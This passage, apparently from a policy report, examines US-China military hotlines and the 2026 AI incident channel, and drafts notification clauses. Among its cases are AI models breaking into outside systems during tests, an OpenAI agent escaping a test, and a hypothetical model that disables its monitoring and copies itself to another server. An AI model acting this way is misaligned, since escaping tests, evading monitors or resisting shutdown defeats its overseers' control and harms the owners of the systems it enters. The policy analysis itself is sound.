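But other governments did much of the diplomacy that made the call possible. The Stimson Center's account gives the United States a major role, especially in the last hours, and *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) also places the hotline agreement after outside diplomacy. India insisted on dealing with Pakistan only through the military line, which let it accept a truce without admitting that anyone had mediated. Once both governments were ready to stop, the hotline let them settle the time and terms. It had not stopped them on May 7, when India had already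 decided to attack and Pakistan to respond.

### The American and Chinese lines

In January 1998, the United States and China signed a military maritime agreement after tense encounters at sea, including one in 1994 between an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine. It set up yearly meetings but, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, contained no rules for captains or pilots. The two presidents also got a direct line that year.

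On April 1, 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours, Chinese officials did not return calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many of them. That September, the two militaries discussed the collision under the maritime agreement but signed nothing new. The defense ministries did not have a telephone line between them until 2008.

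The United States and China agreed in November 2014 on rules for encounters between their ships, and extended them to aircraft in a 2015 annex. Ships and aircraft should keep a safe distance and avoid actions such as simulated attacks. In December 2013 the American cruiser *Cowpens* had nearly hit a Chinese ship, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter had done a barrel roll over an American patrol plane. These incidents may have sped up the agreement, but President Xi had proposed such rules in June 2013, before either one, and much of the content came not from the incidents but from a multinational code for naval encounters adopted in April 2014.

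The rules are not legally binding, and there is little sign that they have had a lasting effect on how pilots fly. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. China blames such encounters on American surveillance near its coast.

The record of calls and meetings is mixed.

| Event | What Washington sought | Response |
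|---|---|---|
| NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | A call between the presidents | Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week |
| Chinese fears of an American attack, October 2020 and January 2021 | Calls between the top generals | China took both calls |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan, August 2022 | Continued military talks | China canceled several sets of talks, including the maritime meetings |
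| The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | A call between the defense ministers | China declined |

China refused the balloon call, which is often described as unanswered. The Pentagon requested a secure call immediately after a fighter shot down the balloon on February 4, and the Chinese defense ministry later said it had declined because the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had a week to call first after the balloon entered Alaskan airspace on January 28, but it did not, just as India did not when its missile went astray.

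### Why Beijing may not want to answer

Some Chinese officials and scholars compare a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver. The United States regularly sends ships and reconnaissance planes close to China. If a hotline makes an accident less likely to lead to war, American commanders may feel free to send more. The danger of an accident is also one of the few things that might persuade them to stay away, so a hotline would reduce China's leverage somewhat. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defense Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft not to come near Chinese waters and airspace.

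A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose the United States makes 1,000 flights a year near China, one in 500 leads to a serious incident, and one incident in 20 escalates. That makes 0.1 escalations a year. If a hotline cuts the share of incidents that escalate to one in 50, the figure falls to 0.04. The United States would then have to make 2,500 flights a year to bring the risk back to where it was, an increase few would expect a hotline to cause.

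But Beijing also objects to the flights themselves. Suppose it counts each flight as a harm of 1 and each escalation as a harm of 1,000. The total harm is then 1,100 without the hotline and 1,040 with it. A 6 percent increase in flights, to about 1,058, would cancel the hotline's benefit. A government therefore gains less from a hotline the more it dislikes the activity and the less it fears an accident.

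American officials reply that international law allows these flights and that the United States would make them with or without a hotline. Refusing to talk therefore does not stop the flights, and it makes accidents more dangerous for both countries. At the same conference in Singapore, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that dialogue was a necessity and should not be treated as a reward.

The available evidence favors the American argument. China suspended much of its military contact with the United States for over a year after August 2022, but American surveillance continued. Still, the Chinese suspicion is not absurd, and the Pentagon had a similar worry about crisis centers in 1983.

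Chinese decision-making is another likely reason for silence. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces, while the defense minister mainly handles military diplomacy. An officer who answers the phone before the leadership has settled its position risks saying something the leadership will contradict. In 2001 officials may have been waiting for an agreed account of the collision, in which case a faster line would not have helped.

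### Military crisis communications in 2026

Xi and President Biden agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime meetings resumed the following spring. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides announced that their militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also announced the AI incident channel. The Chinese statement was a single page with little detail, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

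A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 for the fourth time, according to China's defense ministry in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Talks on the memorandum were slow, this time because of divisions within the American administration, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026).

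The two sides had hoped to settle the memorandum before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Putin announced agreements there on November 19 that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), but neither military appears to have announced signing the memorandum by early December. The older arrangements were working normally. Officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 for the annual maritime session and reviewed how the two sides had followed the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

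### What makes officials answer

Officers who talk every week know whom they are calling, and a routine call does not look like a political concession. Regular tests also make an unanswered message easier to interpret. When Moscow and Washington exchanged hourly test messages, a missing reply meant that something was wrong. The American and Chinese defense ministries usually arrange their calls in advance, so an unanswered request could mean a refusal, a delay or an empty office. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the senior White House official on Asia, said that the few times the United States had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

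Regular contact is not enough, however. Indian and Pakistani officers had regular calls but did not discuss the missile in 2022. China has also cancelled regular contacts, whereas the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The person who answers also needs authority. The Indian and Pakistani directors general can arrange a ceasefire because they run their armies' operations, and company commanders use local hotlines at four border posts to settle small violations on the spot. Johnson and Kosygin could explain or threaten military action in 1967 because they controlled it. A Chinese defense minister can do much less, so an American call to the Central Military Commission's staff might be more useful. The generals' calls of 2020 and 2021 are consistent with this, though two calls are little evidence.

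Agreement on a hotline's purpose probably matters most. India and Pakistan both accept that their army hotline is for stopping fire along the Line of Control, and they used it to renew their ceasefire in February 2021. They had no such understanding about a stray air force missile. The United States wants its hotlines with China to control accidents during operations it intends to continue, while China wants those operations to stop. The generals' calls avoided this dispute because they were meant to assure China that no attack was coming.

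The public record probably makes these hotlines look less effective than they are. Washington has a reason to publicize a call that Beijing refuses, while a short conversation that clears up a misunderstanding may never reach the press. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of every attempted call, which neither government has published.

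## 2023–2026: The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication line for incidents involving AI. They already had several lines for military emergencies, and had agreed on very little in nearly three years of on-and-off talks about AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

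On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi did agree on one sentence, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). The United States had made this promise alone in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

The idea also had a history in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials of rival states. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing had run such talks on AI and national security. The participants discussed human oversight of weapons, among other subjects, and compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. If the talks helped produce the one-sentence statement, they probably did so by making the idea familiar in Beijing rather than by working out the wording. Their influence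 is hard to separate from that of the official American requests.

The Lima statement required little change from either government, because neither was known to be planning to let software decide on a nuclear strike. It also does not cover the systems that warn of an attack. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, the decision would still be under human control. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 came from warning systems, and both times people decided how to respond.

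### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organizations. The announcement caused alarm about what such a model could do to banks, power grids and government networks.

Trump visited Beijing the following month, from May 13 to 15. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels. By July 21, the two governments were planning to discuss the risks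 of their most powerful models in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

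Before the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, Gonzalez (2026) reported on September 9 in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Eleven days later, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, writes that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. China's public account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

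For several days it was unclear whether China would accept. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) still wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House announced the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its version the next day.

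### One agreement in two texts

Each government devoted three sentences to the dialogue and the channel. The table compares the two versions, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
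| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference between the US and Chinese texts is the name they use for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence," and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text did not adopt the term. On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing "AI" with the new term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude almost every incident so far. But the administration uses it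 for all AI, so the two texts probably cover the same things.

In its account of the leaders' meeting, China added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control." These are statements of principle, and neither government explained how it would apply them.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on September 28 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, in response to a question about whether the US–China dialogue would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

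### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

In a speech at a New York dinner on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what the American side wanted. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the speech. He expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

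China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Hong Kong-based outlet 凤凰网, reports that Xie called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture. In its account, only Bessent discussed the channel, which he described as something the American side hoped to build.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing this agreement in three ways:

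- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These versions would have very different effects. If an officer sends 50 drones to attack an airfield and each drone chooses its own target there, the third version allows the attack because a human launched it. The first version might not, because no human was involved in choosing the targets. The first version also leaves unclear whether the human would have to approve each decision or could merely watch.

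Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control, which is compatible with all three versions. The Lima statement was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published it in nearly the same words. An oral understanding that only one side has described is much easier to deny or reinterpret.

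By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments left out

Greer said on September 20 that the United States would not discuss its export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the talks. Stanciuc notes that Beijing had wanted to reopen this subject more consistently than any other. Advanced chips are the clearest American core advantage in AI because training and running large models takes enormous numbers of them.

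The agreement did not slow the chip controls. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few.

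Washington also ruled out a limit on submarine patrols in the 1970 talks, and the theory of relative gains explains both that refusal and the one on chip controls well. Looser chip controls would help China much more than the United States. But a patrol limit would have newly restricted both superpowers, whereas the United States already imposes the chip controls on China. Beijing can therefore ask why it should tell the United States about its failures in a technology that Washington is trying to slow down.

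Some Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious from the start. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). Washington did later tighten its controls.

The two governments also left out limits on building or releasing models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lonergan points out that China's latest five-year plan likewise calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

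### What counts as an incident

American officials have described the threshold for an alert in three ways. In New York in September, they set it at an event serious enough to matter for national security. The fact sheet five days later referred only to "SI incidents." In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. China has not published a definition.

The differences would matter in practice. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, the incident would probably qualify under all three descriptions. But suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals. The Chinese government may know nothing about the attack until American officials raise it. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so this may be the kind of incident that American officials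 most want to discuss. Or suppose a laboratory discovers, before releasing a model, that the model can evade the company's monitoring. Nobody has been harmed yet, and a warning would reveal a weakness in one of the country's best models.

The two governments may also worry about different things. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore treat a foreign model spreading banned political material as a serious incident, while Washington would almost certainly call that free speech.

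#### Whether a government would know

Private companies build most of the leading models, and a government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of, which could weaken the channel. Suppose, for example, that an American AI system breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that if it was an attack, there is a 30 percent chance that Washington would use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

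| Share of real accidents that Washington reports | Chance of an attack if an alert arrives | Chance of an attack if no alert arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 25 percent | 88 percent |
| 40 percent | 43 percent | 54 percent |

An alert is reassuring when Washington reports nearly every accident, but Beijing learns little from an alert or its absence when companies keep most accidents to themselves. Even when reporting is nearly complete, Chinese officials who have come to expect prompt alerts may mistake an accident that Washington has not yet discovered for an attack.

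#### Who answers, and what happens next

Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The choice of negotiators gives some indication of who might run it. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 Geneva talks, but in 2026 the Treasury and the trade representative handled the subject for the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the New York talks under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations.

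This arrangement gives the channel access to senior officials who meet often. However, trade officials do not command armed forces or supervise AI laboratories, so they would have to find someone who could stop a model or explain what it had done. The arrangement also ties the channel to the trade relationship. On November 20, the future of the two countries' tariff truce was still undecided. If the truce collapsed, China could easily suspend the AI talks along with the other talks, as it suspended military talks in 2022.

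### A forecast of a crisis

The agreement only loosely fits the definition of a crisis-born agreement. No AI system had caused a disaster, and no public incident had brought the United States and China close to conflict. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, and officials were planning the September talks before Anthropic's first disclosure on July 30, so the summer's disclosures did not start the process.

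The alarm over Mythos is a better candidate, because it came only weeks before the Beijing summit. But Trump had accepted Xi's invitation in November 2025, months before the public heard of the model. Mythos probably made AI a more urgent subject at a meeting that would have happened anyway. The summer's break-ins may then have influenced what the Americans proposed. A dialogue on risks could have led to many measures, and an alert system is an obvious choice after several companies have admitted that their models entered other people's systems. American officials also intended to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents in September, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites.

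The two governments were therefore responding mainly to a forecast, supported by some minor accidents. Like the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the channel is a narrow agreement that did not follow a recent crisis, unless the spring alarm counts as one.

Scientists from China and several Western countries had already met in Venice in September 2024 and called for agreements between governments on emergency preparedness for AI, including incident reporting. No public evidence shows that Bessent's team worked from their statement, and the Cold War precedents are at least as close to what he described. Like the 1971 agreement, the channel he described would have each country report on its own dangerous technology.

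| Question | AI incident channel, as announced in 2026 | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | "AI incidents," without a definition | Some nuclear accidents, false alarms and missile tests |
| Does it limit a core advantage? | No | No |
| What does it force a state to reveal? | Nothing | Certain missile launches, and incidents it considers dangerous enough |
| Who judges compliance? | There is no duty to comply with yet | Mostly the country that had the incident |
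| What does it cost to leave? | Some goodwill | Some goodwill and the rival's launch notices |

The main difference is that the 1971 agreement contained duties, while the 2026 announcements only promise a way to send a message. In this respect, the channel is closer to the voluntary clause on weapons accidents in the 1986 Chernobyl convention.

### A useful start or an empty promise

Supporters of the channel value the contact more than the text. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts considered the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries should get used to talking before the first AI crisis, which fits the record of other hotlines. Supporters can also point to the missile notices of 1971, which were vague at first but which the superpowers built on in 1988.

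Skeptics can reply that the governments could already warn each other. Each has an embassy in the other's capital, and their presidents were due to meet four times in 2026. The generals' calls of 2020 and 2021 went over existing lines. A new line adds little if officials do not want to admit a failure or answer a call. It may even do harm if leaders cite it as a reason not to do more.

The skeptics' description of the agreement was more accurate as of early December. Neither government had to do anything it would not otherwise have done, so the channel had no measurable depth. It may still matter later. The 1971 agreement took nearly two years of talks, while Washington and Beijing announced the channel five days after the American proposal, before working out how it would operate.

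The planned exchange of testing methods might be more useful than the channel. Companies in both countries want to know before they release a model whether it can break into a bank's computers or help someone make a weapon, and a government could share some ways of checking this without giving up its own models. But a rival could also use a good test for dangerous abilities to measure its own progress toward them. In cybersecurity especially, officials on both sides may decide that their best tests are too useful to share.

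## AI measures that could be drafted before a crisis

When Washington and Beijing announced the AI incident channel in September 2026, they had not decided what counts as an incident, who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. Less than two weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure AI crisis line to China as if none existed, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for agreement with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing, as Pearl (2026) reported in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China*.

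Experts in both countries have already worked on parts of the problem. Most of their proposals involve a duty to report incidents, shared definitions, exercises, exchanges of testing methods, rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, a text on human control, or standing contacts between agencies.

### A duty to report serious incidents

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. The United States and China would warn each other about AI accidents. They might also announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as the United States and the Soviet Union announced some missile tests.

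After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed a narrower measure in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a sudden malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Notices would be voluntary and factual, and the channel would not handle attacks that one government blames on the other.

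The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, would also cover unexpected behavior by advanced models and newly discovered vulnerabilities (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Vulnerabilities would be a difficult subject, because a government that reports a software flaw can no longer use it for spying.

One real case shows how much a duty might miss. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst found the report was baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts the episode from a CNN report of September 18 and calls it the closest an AI error is publicly known to have come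 to causing an international military clash. The Pentagon declined to comment.

Most proposed duties would not clearly cover this episode, because the boarding never happened. Notifying Beijing would also have revealed that American forces were tracking the ship and had nearly boarded it by mistake.

### A notification clause in full

A clause that avoids the main faults of the 1971 and 1986 texts might read as follows.

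| Element | Draft text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each party shall notify the other when it learns that an AI system operated from its territory, or by its forces, has acted outside its operator's instructions and has either taken control of computers that run an essential service in the other country or kept running for an hour after its operator tried to stop it. | Officials can apply both tests without estimating the risk of war |
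| Minimum content | The notice shall give the time, the systems affected abroad, whether the event is continuing, what the party has done to stop it, and an officer to contact. It need not identify the model or explain the failure. | The recipient can protect itself, and the sender keeps its technical secrets |
| Time limit | The party shall send the notice within six hours of its government's learning of the event, and updates every 24 hours until the event ends. | The older texts required prompt notice but set no deadline in hours |
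| Duty to reply | The recipient shall acknowledge within an hour. Either party may ask about an event it has detected, and the other shall answer within 12 hours, even if only to report that it does not know. | A government cannot simply wait and hope that its rival has noticed nothing |
| No admission of fault | A notice does not admit responsibility, and neither party shall use it as grounds for sanctions or legal claims. | Fear of blame is a strong reason to keep quiet |
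| Test messages | Duty officers shall exchange a test message every 12 hours. Once a month, the message shall describe an invented incident. | Officers get practice, and a missing reply reveals a fault |

The clause would not affect models, chips or deliberate operations. Its weakest phrase is "outside its operator's instructions," because a government whose hackers had used AI to attack a rival could call the attack a malfunction, and the rival might be unable to disprove it. The clause also requires notice, whereas Elmgren and Koh recommend voluntary notices. Governments would sign a voluntary version more readily, but then neither could complain if the other failed to give notice.

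#### An agent in a port and a model in a laboratory

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. At 2 a.m. Washington time, the agent breaks into the control network of a port in eastern China, and the cranes stop. The company notices at 5 a.m., shuts the agent down and tells the federal government at 11 a.m. The trigger clearly applies because the agent took control of computers that run the port. Washington has until 5 p.m., 15 hours after the break-in, to send its notice.

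Chinese officials would have seen the cranes stop long before that. If they ask about it at 3 a.m., Washington must answer by 3 p.m., two hours before its own notice is due. A domestic law could make that notice come sooner by requiring companies to report such events within two hours of discovering them. The government would then know by 7 a.m. and would owe Beijing a notice by 1 p.m.

In another case, a Chinese laboratory discovers that an unreleased model has disabled its monitoring software and copied itself to a second server in the same building. Staff shut down both copies within 20 minutes. China does not have to give notice, because the model affected nothing abroad and its operators stopped it within an hour.

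American officials would still want to know, since one of their own models might do the same thing. But a report would also show them what the laboratory's best model can do and how it evaded the monitoring. A reporting trigger that covered this case would make the agreement deeper and much harder to sign. The two governments might instead exchange lessons from such cases months later, without naming the laboratory.

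#### How many notices are too many?

Researchers record many AI incidents, most of which no government would treat as an emergency. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 in 2025, up 55 percent from the year before. It also cites a British organization that recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control in 2026 by August, or about seven a day.

At that pace there would be about 2,500 cases a year. We can assume, for illustration, that five of them are dangerous to relations between the two countries, and compare three thresholds.

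| Threshold for a notice | Notices a year | Dangerous incidents reported, out of 5 a year | Share of notices that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recorded case | 2,500 | 5 | 0.2 percent |
| Cases that meet the draft trigger | 24 | 4 | 17 percent |
| Cases that kill many people | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 percent |

The lowest threshold produces too many notices. If duty officers mistake only 2 percent of the harmless ones for emergencies, they will raise 50 false alarms a year along with the five real ones, and their superiors will soon stop listening. The highest threshold produces one notice a decade and leaves 49 of the 50 dangerous incidents in that time unreported. The draft trigger would produce a notice or two a month, few enough for a senior official to read, though its figures are guesses.

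The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could manage thousands of messages a year because most were routine and officers knew what to do with them. An AI channel could similarly put minor cases in a monthly summary and save alerts for incidents that meet the trigger. Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier framework for deciding when and how to use the channel.

Choosing the threshold is also a political problem. According to Huxiu, the September agreement leaves unresolved who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. China does not want one side to decide this alone, which is a good reason to use tests that both sides can apply.

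### Shared definitions and severity levels

Rivals need to agree on what words mean before they can agree on tests. The unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua produced parallel lists of terms, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, which is slow progress for experts who don't have to commit their governments to anything.

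The disagreements can be about substance. Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "secure and controllable," a phrase Xi has used, could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress recommended taking up that offer and starting with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat.

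McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 Chinese and US policy and company documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that China would not accept risk categories that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

A severity scale for AI incidents could follow the one for nuclear accidents, which the IAEA introduced in 1990 and which runs from 1 to 7. It might rate an incident by how many people lost an essential service and for how long. Governments that adopted it would reveal little and accept no limits on their AI systems. An accurate rating would probably come late, however. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 and took a month to raise it to 7, so a government should not have to settle on a rating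 before it sends a warning.

### Joint exercises

In May 2026 Xiao proposed joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In a joint exercise, officials from both countries respond together to an invented incident. In a parallel one, each country's officials work through the same scenario at home, and the two governments compare results afterward.

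American organizations have run similar exercises without Chinese officials. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. The organizers then added signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. An American–Chinese version could show whether officials would mistake an accident for an attack and which information would change their minds.

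Exercises would reveal how quickly each government decides and whose approval it needs. A rival could use that information to time an attack, so officials might act misleadingly during the exercise or send people who would have no role in a real crisis. A parallel exercise reduces this problem because each side can choose what to report, but it also tests less because nobody has to get an answer from the other government.

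### Testing methods without model details

The AI dialogue is supposed to cover testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two sides could discuss how to organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer argues that they should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialized knowledge in fields like biology that could help someone build a weapon.

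Singer sees more to discuss now than there was at the 2024 Geneva talks. The Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

Such measures could start from an accident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the breach. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident and take questions from the Chinese side. It also wanted both countries to publish their research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It argues that the United States could benefit from publishing some of this research even if China published none, because the research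 might make Chinese models easier to control.

That argument works for methods of control but less well for tests, which can help a laboratory learn how to make a model more dangerous. Neither government could easily tell what the other had withheld, so these exchanges would probably start with published methods.

### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, explains why autonomous craft could make encounters at sea more dangerous. A human captain can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even in situations its designers did not foresee.

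The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on such craft modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) supports a similar agreement and would use it to exchange information about where and how armed forces deploy such systems. It could build on the maritime meetings that the United States and China already hold. According to Ruhl, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

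A short set of rules might require each navy to:

- mark autonomous craft so that other crews can recognize them
- program them to keep clear of crewed ships and never simulate an attack
- provide a radio frequency on which a nearby captain can reach a human operator
- return lost craft on request

A rule on lost craft would have covered an incident in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after a diplomatic protest.

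The rules would not limit the size of each fleet, and crews could check compliance with most of the rules by watching and filming. But the rules would reveal something about how the craft behave, which a rival could exploit. For example, if drones always turn away from crewed ships, a fishing boat could herd them. The navies would probably also exclude underwater craft used for spying, as they excluded submarines in 1972.

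Experts have done little preparatory work on drafting these measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day CNAS workshop on confidence-building measures for military AI. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

### A fuller text on human control

The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend it to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

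Warning systems are the obvious place to start. Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated data to train a system to detect nuclear attacks, because there are almost no real attacks to learn from, and that officers may trust the system too much. A text might state: "Neither party shall treat an AI system's output as confirmation of an attack until a person has checked it against a source the system did not process." This rule would require more than the Lima statement does. An officer who only approves whatever appears on the screen would not satisfy the rule.

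On conventional weapons, a Chinese defense ministry spokesperson said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But broad declarations have been losing support. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, not including China, signed a text on military AI in 2024, but only 35 of 85 countries signed its successor.

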